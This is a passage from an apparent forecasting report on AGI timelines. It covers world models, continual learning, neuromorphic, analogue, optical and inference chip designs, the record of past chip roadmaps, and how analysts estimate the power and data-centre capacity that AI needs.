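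*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor in October with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. The successor uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to steer the simulation. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) explains that Gemini plans in the background to keep the simulated world consistent, and that longer sessions still contain visible errors.

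The Genie team is mainly interested in robotics and in simulating disasters, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. Generated worlds could let a robot practise thousands of times without breaking anything. This practice helps only if the simulation gets the relevant physics right, since a robot trained in a world where objects slide through tables will fail in a kitchen. The Pentagon has a similar interest in simulation. Its research office sponsored the National Academies' *Workshop Session on Transformative S&T for the Department of Defense* (2025), which covered AI beyond language models and had an agenda that included using simulated data where real data are scarce or classified.

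World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a similar kind of model that generates up to a minute of video at a time. The company reports that its performance improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. If that holds, forecasters could extrapolate world models much as they do language models. But they would need to choose the right measure, because better pictures do not guarantee better planning. Cosmos still could not place a cup after training on 20 million hours of video.

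### The case for a new design

LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI, a company that builds world models, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models useful but thinks they will not lead to real intelligence. They handle sequences of symbols well, but in his view a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

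Hours of watching cannot fully explain the gap between children and AI models. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, and V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as much video, yet it grasped a box only a quarter of the time. Children also act on what they see and keep learning from the result.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. Engineers choose the data, the order of training and the rewards, and they have to retrain the model when it encounters something new. A larger training set cannot fully solve this, because real environments always contain rare cases and keep changing. For example, a training set containing every tax form printed by 2026 would not include the 2028 form.

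They propose combining two kinds of learning that children use. System A learns by observation, as when babies get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language. System B learns by trial and error, as when they learn to walk. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. Observation alone cannot easily separate causes from coincidences, while trial and error needs a huge number of attempts, especially for a robot with hundreds of possible joint movements. A third part, System M, decides when to watch, when to act and which experiences to learn from. To build it, they suggest imitating evolution. An outer process would select good starting settings, and an inner one would let each system learn during its "lifetime".

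Dupoux and colleagues present this paper as a roadmap. It is good evidence that current models differ from children, but it does not show that a system must learn as children do to match adults at most tasks. The paper also lists the concern that language models cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge without interacting with an environment. That concern has held up poorly, since models proved new theorems later the same year. Reinforcement learning had given them an environment of a sort, in which a program could check each attempt, but few areas of life can be checked this way.

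### The case for scaling current models

The opposing view is that language models already learn internal models of the world because doing so helps them predict text. In a 2022 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit. However, an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the result does not show that text is enough to learn how physical objects behave, such as what happens when a cup slips.

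Hobbs and colleagues cite studies that found internal structures in larger models that support abstract reasoning. The models form new concepts and use them in later predictions, which counts against the claim that they only memorise and interpolate. But other studies they cite found that models still do worse on systematic reasoning tasks unlike those in their training data. On this evidence, current models have some of the ability that LeCun's side says is missing, and nobody knows how much it will grow with further scaling.

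Developers can also add missing abilities to a language model by combining it with other systems. Genie 4 pairs a scene generator with Gemini, and Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, setting a record for models of that size. If such hybrids keep improving, world models could become part of current systems, and AGI would not depend on replacing those systems.

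### Continual learning, memory and self-monitoring

Section 1535 does not define applications of cognitive science. In practice, most of the discussion concerns three abilities that people have and current AI systems largely lack.

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from experience. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed, so developers instead put more information into its context window (the text it can process at one time) or retrain it occasionally. The Government Office for Science notes that retraining can make a model forget behaviour it learned earlier.

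Memory is closely related. Many systems now save notes and search them later, which helps with facts such as a customer's address. It helps less with skill, just as excellent notes don't give a new surgeon the skill that comes from practice.

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning. An agent that is weak at this can ruin a long task by missing an early mistake and building later work on it. Developers try to improve metacognition by training models to express appropriate uncertainty and by having several agents check one another's work.

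In the two British scenarios where rapid progress continues, AI reaches human level at most cognitive tasks without learning continuously. Instead, it adapts through stored knowledge and fairly regular automatic retraining. The scenarios therefore assume that these methods are good enough substitutes for continuous learning, which Dupoux and colleagues doubt.

Continual learning also affects how to read METR's chart of task lengths, which compares agents with people who are new to the job. An agent that cannot learn on the job remains a newcomer on every task, however long the company has used it. Its measured task length could keep doubling while it remained at a disadvantage to experienced staff.

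### How one missing ability changes a forecast

The OECD's scenario of continued progress has two variants in which some abilities fall behind. Language, creativity and metacognition have a score of 4 in all three versions, where 5 is roughly human level. The others differ:

| Indicator in 2030 | Progress continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 3 |
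| Problem solving | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both variants lose three points in total, so an index that averaged the nine indicators would rate them as equal. A military planner would find them very different. Forgetful AI could write a competent supply plan but would repeat the mistakes of last month's exercise, while Digital-Only AI could learn from the exercise but could not do physical work such as loading trucks.

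Weak physical abilities would delay AGI under the OECD's standard, but not necessarily under the British one, which covers only cognitive tasks. Weak memory could delay AGI under either standard.

Robots were already behind, and in the main version of the scenario, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate that by mid-2030 AI could solve mathematical problems that take an expert more than a month, but could complete only two-day tasks with a simulated robot arm. They blame a shortage of good data, weak performance in unfamiliar places and difficulty with long sequences of actions. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, gave a similar diagnosis in August 2026, calling poor generalisation the biggest bottleneck, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Training on ordinary video, as with V-JEPA 2, could ease the data shortage because much less data would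 have to come from the robot itself.

### What a new paradigm would do to the date

The Government Office for Science thinks AGI may come "significantly later than 2030" if it requires a major change in how developers build AI, for example because the transformer, the design behind current language models, has fundamental limits. It could also come before 2030 if current methods scale fast enough. That might require developers to find good training signals for work that a program can't check, or skills learned on work that a program can check to carry over to work that it can't.

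An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on whether current methods are judged to be enough. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that they are at 60 per cent and, in that case, expects AGI before 2030. Otherwise, the forecaster assumes that researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year from 2030 of finding the missing design, and then need five years to scale it, about the time from the transformer's invention in 2017 to ChatGPT's release in 2022. The forecaster's median date for AGI is before 2030. If the chance that current methods are enough drops to 40 per cent, the median moves to 2038, and at 20 per cent it moves to 2044.

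Even if AGI needs a new design, finding one may not take long. LeCun's company and others are already looking, AI systems may help them, and enormous amounts of compute would already be available for a successful design. A forecaster who agrees with LeCun should therefore widen their range of dates as well as move it later.

### Results that would separate the positions

The most direct test would be to see whether an agent learns on the job. A company could employ one for six months with its usual notes and search tools but no retraining, then compare its success on equally hard tasks in the first and last months. If the agent achieved much of the improvement that a new employee does, the notes and search tools would be working as substitutes for continual learning. If it improved little while newer versions kept scoring higher on METR's tests, Dupoux and colleagues would have the better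 case.

For the physical world, researchers could give robots long tasks in unfamiliar homes, stating only the final goal in words and leaving the cameras wherever the owner put them. V-JEPA 2 was tested with more help than this. Researchers could then compare robots controlled by language models with robots controlled by a JEPA, using the same amount of robot data for each. A clear win for the language models would be strong evidence against the need for a new design.

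Forecasters would also benefit from knowing whether planning improves predictably with scale. When Assran and colleagues enlarged their encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters, its average score at recognising actions and objects rose by 1.5 points, and training on eleven times as much video added 1.0 point. Those gains are small, and they are in recognition rather than planning. A chart of robot success against training compute would show whether world models improve predictably enough for forecasters to extrapolate.

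Both sides could claim a hybrid as their own success, so any bet between them should fix the terms in advance. For example, they could bet on whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system that its developer has not retrained since delivery will do a job it learned in its first month as well as a person with six months' experience. LeCun's side should give that a low probability if the system is built around a language model, and those who expect scaling to be enough should give it a much higher one.

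## What could neuromorphic computing and other new chip designs change, and when?

Better chips could affect the date of AGI by making compute cheaper or by making practical a kind of learning that today's chips handle badly, such as learning on the job. The first effect is easy to estimate. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a chip that did the same work for a tenth of the money and energy would provide a one-time gain equal to about 20 months of that growth. Supporters of neuromorphic computing, the one chip design that Section 1535 names, hope for both.

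### From nerve cell to chip

In an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester described two features of the brain that engineers copy. First, a nerve cell reacts only when a signal reaches it, so engineers let a processor sleep until a signal arrives. Second, the brain stores what it knows in the connections between cells, whereas an ordinary computer fetches data from separate memory chips, processes it and sends it back. Moving the data often takes more energy than the arithmetic.

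The standard model of a nerve cell in this field is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I(t)

V is the cell's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the incoming current and R the cell's resistance. The constant τ sets how slowly charge leaks away. Incoming current raises the voltage, and the leak pulls it back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a brief pulse that is the same size every time, and V drops back to V₀.

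Digital chips compute this in steps, with the resting voltage set to zero:

V(t) = λV(t−1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)

Here λ is the share of charge that survives each step, wᵢ is the weight, or strength, of connection i, and sᵢ is 1 if that input has just spiked and 0 if it has not. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and a single input has a weight of 0.4. If the input spikes at every step, V goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires at the third step. If the input spikes only every fifth step, so much charge leaks away between spikes that V never passes 0.98, and the neuron never fires.

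### When spikes save energy

Because s is always 0 or 1, a spiking chip only has to add weights. An ordinary chip multiplies each weight by an input value, usually even when that value is zero. A spiking chip's energy use is roughly the number of spikes times the energy per spike, while an ordinary chip's is roughly the number of connections times the energy per multiplication.

*STEP* (2025), a project to test spiking models fairly, puts the energy of a multiplication with its addition at 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an addition alone at 0.9, and fetching one bit from a 16-megabyte on-chip memory at 3.12. Counting only arithmetic, a spiking chip uses less energy than a conventional one if each connection carries no more than five spikes (4.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 5.1), so a network that runs for five steps always keeps this advantage.

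The result changes when the energy for fetching weights from memory is included. Fetching an 8-bit weight takes 8 × 3.12, or about 25 picojoules. An ordinary chip fetches the weight once and multiplies, which takes 29.6 picojoules in total. A spiking chip has to fetch the weight again for every spike, which takes 25.9 picojoules each time. The table shows the energy per connection over five steps.

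| Share of steps with a spike | Spiking chip, arithmetic only (pJ) | Spiking chip with memory (pJ) | Ordinary chip with memory (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 2.6 | 29.6 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 12.9 | 29.6 |
| 23% | 1.0 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 64.7 | 29.6 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 129.3 | 29.6 |

The two chips therefore break even when spikes occur in about 23 per cent of steps. If the ordinary chip can also skip zeros, and half its inputs are zero, the break-even rate falls to about 11 per cent.

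Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, compared the energy use of spiking and ordinary networks more carefully. A neuron that can spike up to five times in five steps can signal six values, from 0 to 5, and an ordinary network can send any of these as a single 3-bit number. They therefore compared each spiking network with an ordinary one that uses numbers of matching precision. They also counted the energy needed to update the stored charge at every step and to address each spike to its destination. With five steps and typical neuromorphic hardware, the spiking network used less energy only if neurons fired in fewer than 5.7 per cent of steps.

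A microphone left on to detect speech or a camera pointed at an empty field easily meets that condition. A language model processing a document may not, and in STEP's comparison a spiking network of the type used for language consumed more energy than an ordinary low-precision one once memory was included.

### The largest machines

Intel's Loihi 2 chip, from 2021, holds up to a million neurons and uses about 2.3 watts. In 2024 Intel put 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme.

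| Machine | Builder | Neurons | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (1,152 Loihi 2 chips) | Intel | 1.15 billion | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey (960 Darwin 3 chips) | Zhejiang University, China | over 2 billion | about 2,000 W |
| SpiNNaker2, largest announced system | SpiNNcloud, Germany | 5.2 billion | 0.7 W per chip |

SpiNNaker2 is the most conventional of the three. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processor cores that simulate neurons in software, according to *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026), and 48 chips fit on a board. IBM's NorthPole places memory beside computation, as the brain does, but it is not in the table because it has no neurons or spikes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that NorthPole is up to five times as energy-efficient on image recognition as Nvidia's H100, a widely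 used AI chip from 2022.

Neuron counts are a poor measure of ability. Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain, but the machine lacks an owl's abilities, such as hunting. Simulating a neuron with an equation that has only one voltage also leaves out most of what a living cell does.

Efficiency ratings need similar care. Intel rates Hala Point at 15 trillion operations per second per watt, against 5.65 trillion for the H100. Intel discloses in the small print that it measured Hala Point's figure on a test network fed with random noise, after removing nine in ten connections and with only one in ten neurons active. Intel also gives a rate of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, about a fiftieth of the headline 20 quadrillion, so most of the operations counted in the rating appear to be ones the machine skipped.

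The gains are large on small tasks that suit the hardware. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 simulated a tiny worm's nervous system 1,211 times faster than standard software on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots, and used about 2,200 times less energy. In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart using less than a thousandth of the energy of an ordinary processor. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports that a chip from Peking University modelled brain structures up to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100. None of these ratios carries over to language models, which have billions of weights and much denser activity.

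### Language models that imitate the brain

The best measurements for language come from a model with 370 million parameters that a team ran on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Each signal carries a whole 8-bit number instead of a classic spike, which avoids fetching the same weight several times, and the chip stays idle when the number is zero. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's energy use with that of graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI.

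| Energy per token (millijoules) | Writing an answer | Reading 500 tokens | Reading 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370M model on Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Same model on an H100 | about 10,000 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2 (500M) on a Jetson | 785 to 912 | 17.9 | 4.4 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used about 25 times less energy than the H100, but the H100 was producing only 13 tokens a second, a tiny fraction of its capacity. The H100 is efficient when it can fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens, which is why it overtook Loihi 2 on long inputs. A company that answers thousands of users at once can share each fetch among them in the same way. Loihi 2's advantage therefore applies to a device with one user, such as a drone or a hearing aid, and the fair comparison there is with the Jetson. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites energy savings of up to ten times over such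 small GPUs, but Richter and colleagues' table shows only about a twofold saving for generating text.

Richter and colleagues then trained the model to produce more zeros, so that only a fifth of the multiplications remained. They project, from a formula rather than a run on the chips, that this would cut the energy for generating text from 405 to 75 millijoules per token. Their headline projection is that the chips would read a 500-token input 37 times as fast as a small GPU, but this advantage falls to six times at 8,000 tokens.

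The model itself is very weak. It averaged 42 per cent on six sets of multiple-choice questions where guessing would give about 33, and making it sparser lowered its average by two points. A version with 2.7 billion parameters reached 51 per cent.

China's SpikingBrain models are more capable, but their developers made them on ordinary hardware. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes the first version, with models of 7 and 76 billion parameters built with hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, made by converting Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in under 7,000 GPU-hours. It scored 69 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 73 for Qwen3-4B. The gap was much larger on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for strong school students, where the reasoning version of SpikingBrain2.0 solved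 33 per cent of the problems and Qwen's solved 77 per cent. Further training raised SpikingBrain2.0's score to 47 per cent.

Its most impressive gain was producing the first word ten times faster after an input of 4 million tokens. Pan and colleagues achieved this on GPUs by having the model use only part of the earlier text at each step. They tested the spiking part in simulation, where it roughly halved a chip's power use.

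No brain-inspired language model comes near the frontier at equal cost. SpikingBrain2.0 performs worse than even the small model it was converted from, in a year when the best models solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Converting existing models also adds a delay, because developers must first train the original on ordinary chips.

### The case for scaling up

Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues argue in *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (*Nature*, 2025) that small results do not show what the approach can do, because nobody has tried it at the scale of deep learning or with comparable tools. They expect sparse activity to let models grow larger for the same energy. Neuromorphic chips can also learn locally, with each connection adjusting to the activity around it, which would avoid the energy-intensive process of sending errors back through every layer. The human brain shows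 that a system of this kind can be intelligent on about 20 watts.

They compare the field today to deep learning just before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current boom in 2012 using only two GPUs. They suggest that a similar breakthrough might need only a few neuromorphic chips. But AlexNet's developers had a training method that had worked since the 1980s and chips whose development sales to gamers had already funded, and neuromorphic computing has neither yet.

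Spiking neural networks are difficult to train because a spike either happens or does not. Developers train ordinary networks by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, but in a spiking network such a change usually leaves the spikes exactly as they were. Researchers get around this by treating the spike as a smooth curve during training. The method works, but it must record every past step, and *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) notes that its memory use therefore grows with time. Pan and colleagues removed much of the neuron's biological behaviour because it did not suit large-scale training on GPUs.

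Kudithipudi and colleagues accept many of the complaints about neuromorphic software. Programmers often need to know a particular chip in detail, and a model written for one machine may not run on another. They also think investors have held back because the field has no mathematical proof of its advantage. Quantum computing has one in Shor's algorithm, a much faster way to factor large numbers. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, are enthusiastic about the technology but think data centres are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside Nvidia's soon. They expect the first uses in sensors, robots and small drones.

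Neuromorphic chips also have to compete with GPUs that keep improving. Tobi Delbruck, who has worked on neuromorphic sensors since the 1990s, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while ordinary digital chips kept improving. Katti and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of computing has doubled every 1.57 years on average over the long run. At that rate, Hala Point's 2.7-fold lead over the H100 would last a little over two years, even if the rating were fair. By comparison, researchers were still using Loihi 2 in autumn 2026, five years after its release. But Katti and colleagues also think that ordinary chips are nearing a physical limit on energy per operation. If they are right, efficiency gains in ordinary chips will slow and a lead of that size could last.

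Of the possible benefits for AGI, continual learning is the most important and the least tested. Intel hopes that language models on future neuromorphic hardware could learn continuously, without periodic retraining. In the pole-balancing experiment, a chip learned from its own actions, but the task was one that a control engineer can solve with a few equations. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik object to how current AI systems learn, and no chip provides the learning method that those systems lack.

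### What SyNAPSE and the Human Brain Project promised

Government forecasters have reason to be cautious here, because two large public programmes missed their targets for brain-like machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began SyNAPSE in 2008 to build a computer similar to a mammal's brain in form, function and architecture. IBM, the main contractor, said its long-term goal was to fit 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections into less than two litres, using one kilowatt of power.

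In 2014 IBM delivered TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons and 256 million connections that used only 65 milliwatts. Reaching 100 trillion connections would have taken about 390,000 chips, using 25 kilowatts and about 170 square metres of silicon. The largest TrueNorth system in Kudithipudi and colleagues' survey had 67 million neurons, and the chip has since been discontinued. The same IBM group's next major design, NorthPole, did not use spiking neurons as TrueNorth had.

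The EU's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who conceived it, had said he could simulate a whole human brain within about a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that the plan was premature and badly run, and the project changed its leadership and narrowed its aims. It produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a shared research platform and two neuromorphic machines, but no simulated human brain. One of the machines, Manchester's SpiNNaker, was designed to run a billion neurons, but the most anyone had run on it was 235 million, by Kudithipudi and colleagues' count.

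Both programmes came closer to their hardware targets than to their scientific ones. In 2013 *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* estimated that the chips for a machine the size of the human cortex would cost about $20 million. A large company could easily have afforded that, but nobody knew how to program such a machine to be intelligent.

Researchers in the field have admitted to limited progress and setbacks. *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (2014) acknowledged that progress might look "disappointingly small" compared with that of conventional engineering. In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, Muir and Sheik (2025) describe "several false starts" before arguing that this time is different.

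Recent forecasts are not obviously better. Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, but the largest in the table above has about half that. They also cited a forecast that the market for neuromorphic chips would reach $557 million in 2026. According to *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*, the market analysts Yole Group put sales of neuromorphic sensing and computing at $28 million in 2024 and expect $822 million by 2029. The two market forecasts probably cover different products, but Yole's would still require sales to roughly double every year for five years.

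### Computing in memory

Some designers go further than placing memory beside the processor and let the memory do the arithmetic. They lay out wires in a grid and put a tiny resistor at each crossing, whose conductance G (how easily current passes) stores one weight. The input values arrive as voltages V on the rows, and the current in column j is

Iⱼ = Σ GᵢⱼVᵢ

Each resistor performs a multiplication through Ohm's law, and each column wire adds up the resulting currents. The grid of resistors therefore does all of a network layer's multiplications at once, without moving any weights.

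Computing with resistors is imprecise because resistors of the same design differ from one another and their values drift over time. IBM's HERMES chip, which works this way, reaches 9.8 trillion operations per second per watt at low precision but only 2.5 trillion at high precision, less than half the H100's rating. Part of the gap with the H100 comes from HERMES's older manufacturing process. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, points out that digital designs can use the most advanced processes and behave the same way every time, while analogue designs have an intrinsic energy advantage.

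*In-Sensor-Memory Computing* places fully analogue designs at levels 4 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning engineers have tested components in the laboratory or in somewhat realistic conditions. Digital versions, which use standard memory, are much closer to the market.

### Optical and stacked chips

An optical chip represents numbers as properties of light, such as brightness, and multiplies and adds them by letting beams interfere. The light itself generates very little heat. But light is hard to store, so the chip must keep converting between light and electricity, which uses much of the energy saved. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard image and language networks at nearly full accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. That is well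 below the H100's efficiency, even after allowing for the optical processor's higher numerical precision.

Light is much more useful for carrying data between chips than for computing, and glass fibre already outperforms copper over longer distances. In March 2025, Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics. These switches let more chips work together for the same power, but they do not change how a chip computes.

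Stacking shortens the distance that data travels. Every H100 already sits beside stacks of memory chips, and the next step is to put memory and processors directly on top of one another. Katti and colleagues estimate that making a conventional design ten times larger raises the energy it uses for communication about 1,000-fold. The increase is 100-fold if small memories are spread across the chip, and only about 32-fold if memory is stacked in three dimensions. Because the inner layers of a stack are hard to cool, the researchers think stacking on this scale will work only if few parts are active at once. It may therefore eventually depend on the sparse activity that neuromorphic researchers have been developing.

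### Specialised inference chips

To write one token, a language model normally has to read all its active weights. A model with 50 billion parameters of one byte each needs 50 gigabytes of data per token, and an H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a single user gets at most about 67 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Specialised inference chips are designed to raise this limit. Those made by the American company Groq keep the weights in fast memory on the chip. But each of Groq's first chips held only about 230 megabytes, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would have needed more than 4,000 of them.

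Specialised chips that use standard manufacturing and run ordinary models can reach customers quickly. Google designed its first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for inference only, and deployed it in data centres in about 15 months, by 2015. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Unlike a GPU, a specialised chip may lose its speed advantage if developers move to a different model design.

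### How the chip industry's own roadmaps fared

From the 1990s to 2016, chipmakers published regular roadmaps that looked about 15 years ahead, first for the United States and later worldwide. These roadmaps are probably the best case of long-range hardware forecasting, because the forecasters were the people building the technology. Their tables marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet.

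The roadmaps underestimated how quickly chip features would shrink. The 1994 US edition projected 180-nanometre features in 2001 and 70-nanometre features in 2010. Manufacturers reached 180 nanometres in 1999 and were selling 65-nanometre chips by 2006. The roadmap may have sped up this progress, since suppliers knew what tools to prepare and each company tried to beat the published date.

Semiconductor industry roadmaps were far too optimistic about clock speeds. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors projected that processors would run at nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, but desktop chips that year ran at about 4. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors needed proportionally less voltage, which kept chips cool as they got faster. Once that stopped being true, faster chips would have overheated. Katti and colleagues note that clock speeds have barely changed in nearly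 two decades. The industry instead used its extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip, and GPUs, with thousands of small cores, benefited most.

Dates for large changes in manufacturing also slipped. The roadmaps scheduled a move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across for 2012, but the industry never adopted them. The last international edition, in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking around 2021 and that chipmakers would build upwards instead. Critical dimensions have almost stopped shrinking and stacking has spread, but manufacturers have kept fitting in more transistors by changing their shape and layout.

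The roadmap's 2001 forecasts for 2016 were roughly right about how many transistors a chip would hold but wrong by a factor of seven about how fast it would run. Transistor count, which chipmakers were working on directly, proved more predictable than the performance people expected from it. For AI chips, a forecast of memory per chip is similarly more trustworthy than a forecast of how much cheaper intelligence will become.

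### The horizon for each design

A chip design belongs to the short horizon, up to about 2029, if companies already sell it or have a working product that existing factories can make and that can run existing models. Designs that work in the laboratory but still need new software, materials or training methods belong to the medium horizon, up to about 2035, or later.

| Design | Horizon | Reason |
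|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference chips | short | already in data centres |
| Stacked memory and optical links | short | on sale; gains come step by step |
| Neuromorphic chips in sensors and small robots | short | sparse signals; some vision chips use under 15 milliwatts |
| Processors and memory stacked in many layers | medium | heat limits how many parts can be active |
| Analogue computing in memory | medium | laboratory chips; drift and variation unsolved |
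| Neuromorphic chips for large language models | medium at the earliest | measured only on very small models |
| General-purpose optical computing | long | conversion costs cancel the saving |
| Brain-scale machines that learn continuously | long | no known method for making them intelligent |

Forecasters can give neuromorphic computing almost no weight in a short-horizon forecast of AGI. A forecaster looking to 2035 might give it a small chance of mattering, and should raise that chance if someone runs a model of at least 100 billion parameters on neuromorphic hardware and uses less energy per token than a fully loaded GPU of the same year. The technology could matter sooner to the Pentagon, because a small drone that can see and steer on a few milliwatts would be useful whether or not it brings AGI closer.

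## How are the chips, electricity and data centres needed estimated?

Analysts have three ways to estimate the chips, electricity and data centres that AI companies need. They count chips, work back from the size of a training run, or add up the projects that developers have proposed.

Electricity estimates come in two units. Power, in gigawatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and it determines how large a grid connection the site needs. Energy, in terawatt-hours, is the total electricity used over a period. A site that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours.

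### Counting chips

The simplest formula is

power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

where the overhead covers cooling and losses in distributing electricity around the site. One million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, with an overhead of 1.2, need 1.68 million kilowatts, or about 1.7 gigawatts. If the site runs at 80 per cent of that on average, it uses 1.68 × 8.76 × 0.8, or about 12 terawatt-hours a year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 1.7 gigawatts as roughly Seattle's peak demand.

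That answer is right only if the 1.4 kilowatts already include each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. A chip's data sheet gives only the chip's own power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the other server equipment, and then by 1.2 for cooling and distribution at companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 elsewhere. If 1.4 kilowatts is the data-sheet figure, the million chips need 2.9 gigawatts with the 1.2 multiplier and use about 20 terawatt-hours a year. A grid connection planned without the other server equipment would be little more than half the necessary size.

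Analysts can also work backwards from a data centre's equipment to estimate what a company has built. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It thinks about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Senator Banks included cooling among the physical signs he asked the Pentagon about in connection with secret data centres, but Epoch AI's accuracy figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

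Analysts estimate the number of chips worldwide from chipmakers' revenue and prices. Most of the 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of two. Some of the chips sold are not yet in use, because companies need time to install them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running.

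### Working back from a training run

A forecaster who expects training runs of a certain size can estimate the power they need without knowing how many chips anyone will buy:

P = C / (T × ε)

Here P is the power, C the number of operations in the run, T its length in seconds, and ε the number of useful operations the site performs per joule of electricity. For an H100, ε is about 5.4 × 10¹¹. The chip can perform at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. Its rated power is 700 watts, or about 1,460 watts with Epoch AI's overheads.

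In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could carry out training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, and that such a run would need about 6 gigawatts. Hobbs and colleagues cite this estimate in the OECD's scenarios. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the larger run would take 2 × 10²⁹. The table shows how much power that run would need under different assumptions.

| Length of run | H100 efficiency | 3.6 times as efficient | 12 times as efficient |
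|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 71 GW | 20 GW | 6 GW |
| 200 days | 21 GW | 6 GW | 1.8 GW |

The estimate of 6 gigawatts therefore requires either much longer runs than today's or much better chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, new chips would reach 12 times the H100's efficiency in about 2030, though a real cluster would also contain older chips.

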